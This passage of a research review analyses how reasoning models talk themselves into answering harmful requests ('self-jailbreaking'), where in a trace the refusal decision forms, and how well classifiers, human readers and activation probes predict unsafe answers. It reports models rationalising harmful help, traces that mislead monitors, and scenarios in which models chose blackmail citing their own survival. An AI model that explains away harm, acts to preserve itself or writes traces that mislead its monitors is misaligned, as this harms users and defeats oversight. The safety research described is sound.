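Mao and colleagues report correlations of 0.83 and 0.85 between their automatic Self-Jailbreak labels and those of two human experts. Correlation is an odd measure for unordered categories, because the result can depend on how the researchers number them. Most disagreements were over whether to choose Logical Fallacies or Benign Reframing, so the share of warnings is probably more reliable than the shares of those two categories.

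A figure like 93.7% makes it sound as if reasoning causes almost all the failures, but another of their tests points the other way. They gave three Qwen3 models 2,000 harmful requests with thinking switched on and off:

| Model | Harmful answers, thinking off | Harmful answers, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.9% | 41.5% |

Thinking made each model less safe, but the rate of harmful responses without it was already 74% to 91% of the rate with it. In many of these cases, the model would probably have helped even without the excuse in its trace.

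### Fifty safety examples

A small amount of safety training largely fixed the problem in s1.1-7B. Yong and Bach retrained its base model on the same 1,000 problems plus 50 examples from the STAR-1 dataset. Each example pairs a harmful request with a response that identifies the relevant policy, explains how the request violates it, and refuses. Unsafe answers on StrongReject fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss in reasoning ability. The same training cut a Llama model's rate from 81.7% to 8.1%. On WildJailbreak's disguised requests, the two models still gave unsafe answers 19.7% and 24.6% of the time.

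After retraining, about 37% of the model's safe answers still followed a trace that contained self-jailbreaking. In one such case, the user asks how to create a computer virus, and the model considers discussing viruses in a historical context. It then notes that the user asked for instructions, and that refusing is better even if the user is only curious.

In argument terms, the later sentences counter the excuse, and the harm remains a reason to refuse. A detector that flagged every guess about the user would raise a false alarm here. The links between sentences therefore provide information that a label for the guess alone doesn't. But better arguments may not fully explain the refusals, because the retrained model's activations also showed a weaker tendency to comply overall.

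Mao and colleagues tried to correct the faulty steps. They had models rewrite the risk analysis and response strategy in their own traces, kept the original recognition of risk, and trained on about 14,000 of the results. Unsafe answers from Qwen3-32B on 250 WildJailbreak prompts fell from 35.2% to 3.2%, while its score on a maths competition stayed at about 82%.

Another method left the faulty reasoning in place and added a self-check after it. This worked well only if the model didn't learn to imitate the faulty reasoning. Qwen3-8B's rate of unsafe answers on WildJailbreak was 8.0% when that reasoning was excluded from the training signal and 22.4% when it was included.

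### Why HarmThoughts shows so few excuses

The 85% figure and the percentages in *HarmThoughts* describe different groups, so they don't conflict. In *HarmThoughts*, about 70% of the traces that turn harmful are Direct, with no warning or excuse shortly before the harm begins. The 85% applies only to unsafe answers whose traces contain an excuse, which are 20% to 60% of all unsafe answers. Multiplying the figures gives a range of roughly 17% to 51% of unsafe answers in which the model both recognised the harm and explained it away. For comparison, Gateway patterns, with an excuse just before the harm, account for about 16% and 25% of traces from two of the models in *HarmThoughts*.

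The search window also matters, because GPT-5 searched whole traces for excuses, while Kakkar and colleagues searched only the five sentences before the entry point. Their dataset, HarmThoughts, averages 2.87 risk acknowledgements and 0.77 intent rationalisations per trace. Warnings are therefore common in the dataset, although some come after the harm has begun and a few traces may account for many of them.

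The traces in HarmThoughts are also longer, averaging 56 sentences compared with about 33 in Yong and Bach's hand-labelled set. A longer trace leaves more room for planning between an excuse and the harm. Some HarmThoughts prompts tell the model to play a character without restrictions, and an excuse is less necessary once the model accepts the role. The reasoning in every HarmThoughts trace was rated harmful or partly harmful, whereas Yong and Bach selected unsafe cases by the final answer.

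The labels differ too. Self-jailbreaking covers what Kakkar and colleagues divide into intent rationalisation (the user is harmless), constraint reframing (the task is harmless) and refusal suppression (the model should refuse but carries on). In HarmThoughts, the first two don't require the model to have recognised any harm. Performative safety counts as a Gateway, but a plan to add a disclaimer isn't clearly self-jailbreaking under GPT-5's instructions. For Mao and colleagues, such plans are the most common kind of self-jailbreaking.

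HarmThoughts is public, so researchers could check how much of the gap comes from the five-sentence window. They would find the share of traces in which an excuse follows a warning at any point before the harmful task begins, and compare it with the share inside the window. This check would still miss some excuses where annotators marked the start of the harmful task too early.

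## Where in the trace the decision to refuse is made

A model may reach its decision at a particular sentence even if it seldom states that decision. Labels can't identify the sentence, because they describe only the text. For example, a trace may drop a warning in its third sentence when the model was going to help all along. To locate the decision, researchers stop a model partway through its trace, have it finish many times from that point, and count the refusals. Two groups have run such experiments on harmful and borderline requests.

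### Resampling

The method, called resampling, comes from research on mathematical reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues developed a sentence-by-sentence version in the same paper as their attention-blocking scores, which matched discourse links poorly. They used 20 traces from a distilled DeepSeek model, a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one's traces. For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it, so that the model had to write a new sentence there. Then they compared the final answers.

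Often the model writes nearly the same sentence again, which reveals little about whether it mattered. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only the replacements that differed enough in meaning, and defined the importance of a sentence S as

importance(S) = D_KL[p(answer | S replaced) ‖ p(answer | S kept)]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If a model refuses 90% of the time when the sentence is replaced and 50% of the time when it is kept, the importance is about 0.37. The measure is never negative, so a sentence that made refusal more likely would also score above 0.

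An older test cuts the trace off and makes the model answer immediately. On the same maths traces, calculations had the largest effect on these forced answers, while plans and expressions of doubt had the largest effect under resampling. Forced answers improve after a calculation because the model can't give the right answer before doing it. But if the model was always going to do that calculation, the right answer should be attributed to an earlier plan.

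The same thing can happen with a refusal. Suppose a model always recalls its policy in the tenth sentence of its trace and then refuses. The model might comply if forced to answer after the third sentence, but it would refuse every time if allowed to continue reasoning from there. The forced-answer test would place the decision at the tenth sentence, and resampling would place it at or before the third.

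Content can also come back after researchers remove it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) define an idea's resilience as the number of removals needed to keep it out of a trace. If researchers replace a sentence that warns about privacy and the model writes the warning again four sentences later, that single replacement will make the warning look unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore also measure importance using only continuations in which the idea never returns.

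### With and without a fixed trace

The first safety experiment comes from Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* They collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five benchmarks. Before looking at single sentences, they asked whether the trace as a whole affects whether the model refuses.

In a small example, two models each write two traces for the same request and then give four answers from each trace. An answer scores 1 if it helps and 0 if it refuses.

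| | Answers from trace A | Answers from trace B | Standard deviation, all answers | Standard deviation within a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both models help half the time. Fixing Model 1's trace removes all the variation in whether it helps, so the outcome depends entirely on which trace it writes. Fixing Model 2's trace leaves the variation unchanged, so the decision must occur when it writes the answer.

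Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled up to five traces per prompt and five answers per trace, and a language model scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full help). They added another 500 borderline prompts for this comparison because GPT-OSS-20B refused so many of the original prompts.

| Model | Average score | Standard deviation, all answers to a prompt | Standard deviation within a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
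| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace cut the variation by about half in the two DeepSeek models and by 93% in GPT-OSS-20B. This is evidence that the trace has a real effect on the answer, because the model answers from the prompt and the trace alone. If two traces for the same prompt reliably lead to different answers, the difference must come from the content of the traces.

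Some of the drop would appear even if traces had no effect. If a model refuses 24 times out of 25 regardless of what it writes first, the standard deviation of all 25 answers is about 0.20. Four of the five traces have no variation, so the average standard deviation within a trace is 0.08, a 60% drop produced by chance alone. The 93% drop for GPT-OSS-20B is too large to explain this way, but the smaller drops for the other models are harder to interpret.

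The results for individual prompts in the paper's appendix are more convincing. For one prompt, the model answered ten times from each of five traces, and the average scores for the traces were 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0.97. The model refused after some traces and complied after others, but its answers from the same trace almost always agreed.

A complete trace often ends by stating what the model will do, so it isn't surprising that the answer agrees with it. The variation that remains in the DeepSeek models may be more informative. The two models in which Zhou and colleagues found frequent mismatches between trace and answer were both distilled. On a second set of harmful requests, the mismatch rates were 20% to 22% for these two and 6% for GPT-OSS-20B, so the end of a distilled model's trace is evidently a less reliable guide to its answer.

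### From one sentence to the next

To find where in the trace the decision is made, Yamaguchi and colleagues applied Bogdan and colleagues' method to 32 prompts, sampling ten continuations from each sentence. They chose prompts on which different traces led to different outcomes. On a request that the model always refuses, every sentence would appear to have no effect.

The opening sentences of the DeepSeek Llama model's trace often determined whether it refused. On some prompts the first sentence was enough, and openings with almost the same meaning consistently led to opposite outcomes. When the researchers had the model continue a given opening 15 times, some openings produced a refusal every time and others produced help nearly every time. The effect largely carried over to the DeepSeek Qwen model, which was distilled from the same teacher model. But several openings left the outcome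 uncertain, with average scores between 0.3 and 0.6.

In GPT-OSS-20B, the chance of refusal changed more gradually over the trace, so there was often no single sentence where the decision was made.

These results are a serious problem for reading a distilled model's trace as an argument, because the exact wording of the opening sentence could decide the outcome before the model had mentioned any harm. That sentence usually restates the request. In argument terms it is the goal premise, in ReasoningFlow it is a restatement with no outgoing links, and in HarmThoughts it is neutral. Every scheme treats it as the least important sentence in the trace.

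Other work on distilled models also suggests that the start of the trace matters. Yang and colleagues trained an artificial token to make a model safer and placed it at the start of the trace, which sharply reduced unsafe answers. A token trained the same way but placed at the start of the user's prompt gave no improvement.

Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a distilled model learns the form of deliberation from its teacher without learning to use it. GPT-OSS-20B was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards reasoning that leads to better answers. But the researchers point out that the two models also differ in size and in many other ways, so comparing this one pair can't show that distillation explains the difference. Ten continuations per sentence is also a small sample. If a model would refuse 80% of the time from some point, all ten continuations will be refusals about one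 time in nine, and the outcome will wrongly appear settled.

### A forecast from the first token

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, looked for the decision even earlier. They studied Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. Their 2,500 harmful prompts were harder than those in the usual benchmarks. Most were disguised requests from WildJailbreak, and the rest came from a set about national security and public safety. They added 6,750 harmless prompts, many of which sound harmful. They used a vote among four guard models to decide whether each final answer was a refusal.

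Each model wrote one trace and answer per prompt. A linear probe trained on the model's activations at the first token of the trace predicted whether the model would refuse or comply, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95 on prompts not seen in training. Its balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on refusals and on compliance, was between 76% and 88%. A similar predictor given only the first word did little better than guessing, so the probe relies on information in the activations beyond the identity of that word.

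The signal appears late in the model's processing of the prompt. Probes trained at earlier positions did poorly, but performance rose sharply near the end, just before the trace starts.

*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) puts a model's internal states into words while it reads and responds to unsafe clinical requests. Signs of concern about safety appeared during reading, but refusal language was mostly absent until the model began to respond. Among the 14 requests that the model refused, refusal language appeared in 5 during reading and in all 14 during the response. It appeared in none of the 6 responses where the model gave in. The apparent disagreement with Ri and colleagues could reflect the small sample, since with 20 cases an early signal would have to be very strong to stand out. The two findings are also compatible if the decision forms just before the response, when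 Ri and colleagues' signal rises.

A probe that predicts the outcome hasn't necessarily detected a decision. Models refuse blatant requests more often, so a probe could score well by detecting how blatant the request is. Ri and colleagues' text-only predictor was given only the first word of the trace, so it can't rule this out. A classifier given the request would be a better comparison.

A model's activations at the first token depend only on the prompt and that token, so if two traces for the same request begin with the same token, the probe must give them the same score, even if the model refuses in one and helps in the other. The probe can forecast how often the model will refuse a request, but not which of those traces will end in a refusal.

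### After a fifth of the trace

To see how much the rest of the trace adds, Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces per prompt and cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From each cut, they had the model give eight final answers. If a share q of the eight are refusals, the variance is

4q(1 − q)

The score is 0 if all eight answers agree and 1 if they split evenly. Seven refusals and one answer that helps give 0.44. If a coin flip decided each answer, the score would average 0.875, because eight flips usually don't split evenly.

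After 20% of the trace, the average was already below 0.2 for every model, and it fell further with longer prefixes. Ri and colleagues conclude that later thinking mostly follows the direction set at the beginning of the trace.

The result is weaker than it looks because coin flips are an easy standard to beat. Few prompts have a near-even chance of refusal, and Qwen3-8B refused only 6% of the harmless prompts in the main set. If it refused each one 6% of the time at random, regardless of the trace, the variance would still average about 0.20. Yamaguchi and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing variation with and without a fixed trace on the same prompts.

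The decision can also change while the variance stays low. A model might help in all eight answers when its trace is cut off at 20% and refuse in all eight after finishing it. The variance would be 0 both times, even though the extra thinking reversed the decision. The cut forces an answer, so the test has the same weakness as the older method in mathematics.

Ri and colleagues also tested for such reversals by sampling 32 answers per prompt with thinking on and 32 with it off, then comparing the majority outcomes. Depending on the model and the set of prompts, thinking changed the majority outcome for 3% to 30% of prompts, but it didn't make the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. With thinking on, Qwen, Olmo and Phi tended to help more with both kinds of request, and GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse both more often. Making the models continue past their natural stopping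 point had little further effect.

### When a trace changes sides

The test closest to a search for where safety considerations drop out concerns stance changes, where a trace switches between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Ri and colleagues randomly selected 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts and sampled four traces for each prompt. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral, and each sentence got the majority label.

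On a sample of traces, the three labellers had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.636. All three agreed on 64% of sentences, and they chose three different labels on only 1.3%. No humans checked the labels. The labellers also had instructions to mark a sentence as leaning towards refusal if it raised a safety concern, even if the model showed no sign of refusing. This blurs the idea of a stance, but it is useful here because a safety concern followed by a plan to help counts as a stance change.

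For each change in stance, the researchers cut the trace at the last sentence with the old stance and again at the last sentence with the new one. They sampled 100 final answers from each cut and compared the refusal rates.

In the invented trace about a partner's messages, the second sentence raises the invasion of privacy, and the third to fifth sentences lean towards helping. The cuts would come after the second and fifth sentences. Suppose 40 of the 100 answers at the first cut are refusals, and 5 of the 100 at the second. The refusal rate falls by 35 percentage points, which matches the text's shift towards helping. If the counts were 3 and 2, the model would already have been very likely to help when it wrote about privacy. Ri and colleagues call an outcome locked if at least 95% of the answers at the first cut fall on one side.

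Stance changes turned out to be uncommon and mostly without effect:

- Between 15% and 34% of traces contained at least one, depending on the model.
- Between 71% and 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate.
- About three quarters (73% to 77%) happened when the outcome was already locked.
- Of the changes that did have a significant effect, 87% to 98% pushed the outcome in the direction that the text suggested.

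Most of the visible back-and-forth in these traces therefore had little effect on the answer. When it did have an effect, a reader would nearly always have guessed correctly which way it would change the answer.

"No significant effect" can mean a small effect as well as none. With 100 answers in each group, a shift in the refusal rate from 50% to 60% would usually not reach significance. Small shifts can also add up. Macar and colleagues planted misleading hints in multiple-choice questions, kept the traces that never mentioned the hint, and added progressively longer portions of those traces to a prompt without the hint. The share of answers that matched the hint usually rose gradually, with no jump at any one sentence. A series of weak excuses could likewise make refusal less likely without any single excuse having a significant effect. This can't account for most of Ri and colleagues'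 results, however, because a locked outcome leaves little resistance for the excuses to reduce, unless they favor the opposite outcome.

The models differ in a way that the overall ranges hide. Dividing the average number of significant changes per trace by the average number of all changes gives these shares:

| Model | Stance changes per trace | Significant changes per trace | Share significant |
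|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 | 8% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 | 13% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 | 28% |

Qwen and Olmo switch sides most often, but their switches are the least likely to change the outcome. At most 34% of traces contain any switch, so the traces that do contain one must average more than three in these two models. Such repeated switching is weak evidence that the decision was close. GPT-OSS-20B seldom switches, but when it does, the outcome changes more than a quarter of the time.

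### How the two experiments fit together

Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the trace has a large effect on whether the model refuses, and Ri and colleagues found that it has little. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of prompts. Suppose a model always refuses 45 requests out of 100, always helps with another 45, and could do either on the last 10, depending on what it writes in the trace. A probe that recognises which group a request belongs to can get the first 90 right and guess on the rest, so it will be right about 95 times. Ri and colleagues drew their prompts at random, so most would resemble the 90, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues selected theirs to resemble the 10.

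GPT-OSS-20B appears in both studies. The probe predicted its outcomes well, and its answers to a given prompt seldom varied in Yamaguchi and colleagues' data. On the few prompts where they did vary, the outcome developed gradually. This fits the finding that a larger share of its stance changes have an effect.

Ri and colleagues' own data also show that the first token doesn't fix the outcome. One of the defences they tested makes each trace begin with a five-word reminder to think about safety:

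| Model | Helps with harmful prompts, without and with the reminder | Refuses harmless prompts, without and with the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 68.2% | 6.0% → 13.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 30.7% | 21.2% → 49.1% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 31.9% | 38.5% → 71.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% → 22.5% | 44.9% → 48.8% |

The reminder greatly changed the behaviour of three models, so the opening words of a trace can override the prompt's influence. It had little effect on GPT-OSS-20B, whose outcomes Yamaguchi and colleagues found to depend less on the opening. The reminder also made every model refuse more harmless requests, so it seems to push models towards refusal in general without improving their judgement. Traces under this defence contained fewer stance changes that had a real effect.

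Yamaguchi and colleagues let the model continue thinking after each sentence, while Ri and colleagues made it answer. This difference in method also matters because a model that would help if interrupted, but would always reason its way to a refusal if allowed to continue, would appear committed to refusing in the first test and to helping in the second.

Forcing an answer also hides anything that normally happens between the trace and the answer, because every sample gets the same artificial ending. Yin and colleagues found that the refusal signal falls sharply at that point, although the fall was small or absent in better-aligned models, including Phi and Qwen3 models. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's activations separate harmful from harmless prompts more clearly at the start of the final answer than at the start of the trace. In Ri and colleagues' data, the activations of traces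 that end in refusal and traces that end in help are far apart at the start, closer in the middle and far apart again at the end. Activations in the middle of a trace reflect whatever the model is writing about, which makes any two groups harder to separate, so the smaller distance there needn't mean that the decision has been lost.

Studies also differ on how often models recover late. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) found that the traces of four reasoning models rarely turned harmful. When they did, the answers tended to be more harmful too, as one would expect if the outcome settles early. But when Zhou and colleagues found a mismatch between reasoning and answer, unsafe reasoning with a safe answer was more common than the reverse, so some models do recover at the end.

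It is unclear whether safety is unusual in this respect. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answers of two much larger models to knowledge and science questions. On easy questions, a probe could decode the final answer from the activations long before it appeared in the text. But turning points in the text, such as backtracking, occurred almost only in responses where the probe's predictions also shifted sharply. Stance changes about harm seem less meaningful than these turning points. The comparison is loose, though, because Boppana and colleagues matched turning points with shifts anywhere in the same response, while Ri and colleagues tested the effect of each stance change. Most harmful requests may also be like easy questions, with the answer settled before the reasoning starts.

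### What an intervention does to the trace

Both experiments work mainly with text that the model wrote itself. This is a strength, because rewriting a sentence by hand can understate how much it matters. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into traces from scenarios where models blackmail somebody or leak information. Sentences written by hand or borrowed from other traces had almost no effect on the outcome. When the model itself produced a sentence with the same meaning at that point, blackmail became much less common, and in some cases stopped altogether.

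If adding a handwritten warning to a trace changes nothing, that is weak evidence that warnings don't matter. The warning may have had no effect because it didn't fit the rest of the trace.

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, found in a much simpler task that editing a step can change how much the model relies on it. GPT-OSS-20B added two three-digit numbers step by step, and the researchers changed a digit in one of the steps. The next number changed to match only 39% of the time on average. When the researchers made the model process the altered digit the way it processes an unaltered trace, it relied on the digit more. The model had apparently detected the error and worked around it, so the low rate doesn't show that it ignores its written steps.

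Cutting a trace short is still an intervention, even though it doesn't introduce an error for the model to detect. A model forced to answer after "This could hurt someone" wouldn't have stopped there on its own, and it may refuse simply because a warning was the last thing it wrote. That would exaggerate the effect of some stance changes, which makes it more striking that Ri and colleagues found so few that had any effect.

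### Predictors and causes

A classifier can still use stance changes, excuses or dropped warnings to predict unsafe completions, even if these patterns don't affect the outcome. The patterns and the unsafe completions could have a common cause, most likely the request together with the model's existing inclination to help with it.

Suppose a model receives 50 disguised requests and always helps, and 50 blatant requests and always refuses. A disguise gives it material for excuses, so it writes them more often in the first group:

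| | Traces with an excuse | Traces without |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised requests (model helps) | 30 | 20 |
| Blatant requests (model refuses) | 5 | 45 |

The model helps in 30 of the 35 traces that contain an excuse (86%) and in 20 of the 65 that don't (31%). An excuse is therefore a good warning sign that a monitor should use. But by construction the model decides from the request alone, so deleting every excuse wouldn't change any answers.

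The failure in this example happens before the trace begins, in how the model responds to disguises, and that response is what needs fixing. A developer who treated the excuse as the place where safety failed might train the model to stop writing excuses. The model would still help with all 50 disguised requests, and the monitor would lose its warning sign.

Macar and colleagues found a case where a stated reason had little effect on a model's decision. In the blackmail scenario, models often wrote that their own survival came first, which looks like a motive. These sentences were the easiest kind to remove, disappearing for good after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect. A reader who mapped the argument would naturally make survival the main premise. That map would describe the text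 accurately but overstate how much the survival sentences affected the choice.

In the medical study, the model showed the same safety concerns whether it gave in or refused. Only refusal language separated the two groups of cases, and it did so perfectly, but by then the model was already giving its response.

Something that causes refusals on some prompts can also be a poor predictor of refusal across a benchmark. On some of Yamaguchi and colleagues' selected prompts, the wording of the first sentence determined whether the model refused. If such prompts make up a few per cent of a benchmark, a classifier trained on the whole benchmark could ignore opening sentences and lose almost no accuracy.

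Testing a drop-out point therefore requires more than the trace. Ri and colleagues' cuts would work for this if they came immediately before and after the sentence in question. For the trace about the partner's messages, that means stopping the model after the warning about privacy and again after the guess that the partner "probably wouldn't mind". If refusals fell from 60% to 10% between the two cuts, the guess would have moved the model away from refusing, as it appears to. If they stayed at 60%, something later in the trace must have done so. If they were already at 5% before the guess, the model was ready to help when it wrote the warning. The argument map would then have correctly located where the text drops the safety consideration, but the text would no longer have had much to do with the decision.

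## Predicting an unsafe answer: classifiers, human readers and probes

A monitor can use a pattern in a trace even if the pattern didn't cause the answer, as long as the pattern predicts the answer better than the alternatives do. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) compared how well several kinds of monitor could predict, from a harmful request and a reasoning trace, whether the final answer would be safe. Some of the traces came from s1.1-7B, whose excuses Yong and Bach examined in *Self-Jailbreaking*.

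### How one trace becomes 33 examples

Each model wrote a trace for each request, with a length limit of 500 tokens in the main tests. The researchers cut the trace after its first sentence and made the model answer from there, then repeated this for each later sentence. The benchmark's evaluator marked each answer as safe or unsafe.

The invented trace about a partner's messages would give six examples. If the model refused when interrupted after the privacy warning, the first two sentences would become an example labelled "safe". If it helped when interrupted after "So I should explain how to do it", the first five sentences would become an example labelled "unsafe". Traces from s1.1-7B averaged about 33 sentences, so the 313 requests in StrongReject produced 10,263 examples.

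Chan and colleagues tested the probe on requests it hadn't seen in training, so it couldn't score well by recognising a request. But the 10,263 examples overlap heavily and come from about 300 requests, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent examples would. Most of the labels also describe how the model behaves when interrupted, which is the same weakness as in Ri and colleagues' forced-answer test.

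### The scores

The monitors were of five kinds:

- Harmfulness classifiers: the benchmark's evaluator reads the trace instead of the answer, and if it finds the trace harmful, the prediction is "unsafe".
- A fine-tuned text classifier: ModernBERT, a recent version of BERT, learns from labelled traces.
- Language models: GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, and some stronger models read the trace and make a prediction.
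- Human readers: seven computer science students do the same.
- A linear probe: it uses the model's activations at the end of each sentence, compressed to 50 numbers.

The table gives F1 scores on StrongReject. "Safe" is the positive class, so the scores measure how well each monitor picks out the safe answers, which are the minority. The baseline guesses "safe" at random, about as often as safe answers occur. The second row is calculated from those rates.

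| Monitor | s1.1-7B | s1.1-14B | s1.1-32B | R1-Qwen-7B | R1-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 27.0 | 14.0 | 44.8 | 22.7 | 25.9 |
| "Safe" every time | 43 | 25 | 62 | 37 | 41 |
| ModernBERT | 43.6 | 30.2 | 42.1 | 26.3 | 43.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52.1 | 42.9 | 51.6 | 43.8 | 37.7 |
| Harmfulness classifier, whole trace | 51.8 | 46.8 | 66.2 | 44.0 | 52.2 |
| Linear probe | 69.1 | 54.8 | 75.1 | 56.3 | 58.0 |

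The probe has the highest F1 for every model. It also leads on two other sets of harmful requests, scoring 71.1 on SORRY-Bench and 73.7 on HarmBench for s1.1-7B.

The random baseline is easy to beat, though. A monitor that always predicted "safe" would score 43 on s1.1-7B, almost the same as ModernBERT, and on s1.1-32B it would beat both ModernBERT and GPT-4.1-nano. Only the harmfulness classifier and the probe do better than that monitor for all five models.

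A safety team would care more about catching unsafe answers, and the gap looks smaller on that task. Suppose 27 of 100 answers are safe, and a monitor's precision and recall on safe answers are both 69%. It finds about 19 of the safe answers and wrongly passes 8 unsafe ones, so it catches 65 of the 73 unsafe answers, for an F1 of 0.89 on the unsafe class. A monitor with precision and recall of 52% catches 60 of the 73, for an F1 of 0.82. Predicting "unsafe" every time would score 0.84, so on these assumptions a harmfulness classifier that reads the trace is no more useful than blocking everything.

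Every request in this test is harmful, so blocking all of them would be the right policy. The test can measure how much a trace reveals about the answer that follows, but not how often a monitor would raise false alarms on ordinary requests.

### Where the probe loses its lead

F1 depends on where a monitor sets its cut-off between safe and unsafe. PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises performance over all possible cut-offs, and random guessing scores the share of positive cases. By this measure the probe is clearly ahead for only two of the five models:

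| Model | Linear probe, PR-AUC | Best harmfulness classifier, PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 73.3 ± 4.2 | 58.7 ± 4.5 |
| s1.1-14B | 58.6 ± 6.0 | 58.4 ± 2.3 |
| s1.1-32B | 83.1 ± 2.4 | 76.5 ± 1.5 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.7 ± 5.4 | 53.2 ± 4.0 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 54.2 ± 4.7 | 61.1 ± 1.0 |

On R1-Llama-8B, the distilled DeepSeek model, a content classifier beats the probe, although its F1 is lower. The classifier scores each paragraph of the trace and uses the score of the most harmful one. Its F1 is likely lower because its makers chose its cut-off for judging answers, while the probe learned its own from labelled traces. Choosing a new cut-off on the training traces would take almost no effort and might close part of the gap.

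ModernBERT's scores for R1-Llama-8B are identical to its scores for s1.1-7B, down to the error margins. That is probably a copying mistake, so we don't know how well a text classifier trained on R1-Llama-8B's traces would predict unsafe answers.

Chan and colleagues conclude that the text of a trace is often unfaithful and misleads its readers, while the activations are more reliable. But for a given model, the request and the trace fully determine the activations. The probe has an advantage because it can use the way that particular model processes the text. A sentence like "this is illegal" may come before a refusal in one model and before detailed instructions in another, and a human reader or text classifier has to learn which.

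A further experiment could test this by training a probe on a different model's activations as that model reads the same traces. If the new probe did just as well, the information was readable in the text, and the text classifiers were poor at finding it. The experiment would also remove an imbalance in the comparison, because the original probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples while the harmfulness classifiers and GPT-4.1-nano had none. The researchers put 100 labelled examples in GPT-4.1's prompt, but it still did worse than a probe trained on the same 100. They also tried to fine-tune GPT-4.1, but OpenAI's moderation rules blocked the training data.

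The OpenAI monitors date from 2025, and current models may well read traces better. The probe would still have practical advantages. It works with as few as 50 training examples, and its F1 stays near 70 as traces get longer, while the text classifiers get slightly worse. But it needs the model's activations, which outsiders can't access for most commercial models.

### Human readers

All seven students worked with language models. Some first studied 100 labelled examples, and the others got only the instructions. Both groups then judged the same 60 traces.

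| Group | F1 | Accuracy | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown examples | 0.52 ± 0.05 | 0.76 ± 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Not shown examples | 0.57 ± 0.11 | 0.78 ± 0.07 | 0.50 |

The readers who saw examples did worse, but the difference in F1 is smaller than the spread between individual readers, so it doesn't show that examples hurt performance. More worryingly, if the 60 traces had the same proportion of unsafe answers as the full set, a reader who answered "unsafe" every time would be right about 73% of the time, only a few points below the students.

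Agreement fell more. In interviews afterwards, some readers said they relied on the length of the trace or on words like "illegal", and noted that neither was consistently connected with the answer. The researchers suggest that the readers relied on superficial cues, including transition markers unrelated to safety. One reader "simply could not learn any pattern" from the examples. Another estimated that studying all 100 properly would take at least 12 hours.

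Length and transition markers are crude signs of a trace's structure, and here they misled people. This is evidence against skimming a trace for a "however", but argument analysis also requires identifying which statement the "however" replies to and whether the reply rests on anything in the request. None of the readers were told to map the argument, so the test doesn't show whether mapping would have helped them.

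### Predicting before the trace ends

Chan and colleagues also tested how early the probe can predict the answer that follows the complete trace. For s1.1-7B, its F1 was about 50 before the model had written any of the trace and rose roughly linearly to between 75 and 80 at the end. Before any reasoning, the probe did about as well as the text monitors in the main test, where they could read whatever the model had written. This comparison is rough because the two tests use different labels, but it fits the finding that a probe at the first token can forecast refusals.

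The straight line is an average over many traces, so it would look much the same whether each trace settled its outcome gradually or suddenly, at a sentence that varied from trace to trace. Plotting the probe's score sentence by sentence for a single trace would be more informative. If the predicted chance of refusal fell sharply at the guess that the partner "probably wouldn't mind", the probe and the argument map would both place the drop-out there.

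The researchers also trained separate probes for different combinations of the number of sentences seen and the number still to come. F1 was 35 to 40 for distant predictions made from the first five sentences or fewer. It was 50 to 60 for predictions made from 30 or 40 sentences, even when the answer came 50 sentences later.

A probe trained only to predict the answer that comes immediately after a cut did better at these long-range predictions than the probes trained for them. The researchers take this as a sign that the outcome is largely settled early. The difference could also come from the amount of training data, because the immediate-answer probe can learn from every sentence in a trace, while a long-range probe gets only one example per trace for a given combination. The researchers estimate that a monitor for these models needs to see about half the trace before its predictions are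 reliable.

### Guards that judge the trace itself

Most safety filters, or guard models, check whether a piece of text is itself harmful rather than predict an unsafe answer. The safety benchmark TRACE tests how well they do this for requests, traces and answers. To build it, Wu and colleagues collected 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. Some came from ordinary conversations, and others were harmful, often disguised by one of ten attack strategies. Two safety-trained open models, and copies of them edited to suppress refusals, wrote traces and answers. Three larger language models then voted on whether each part was safe.

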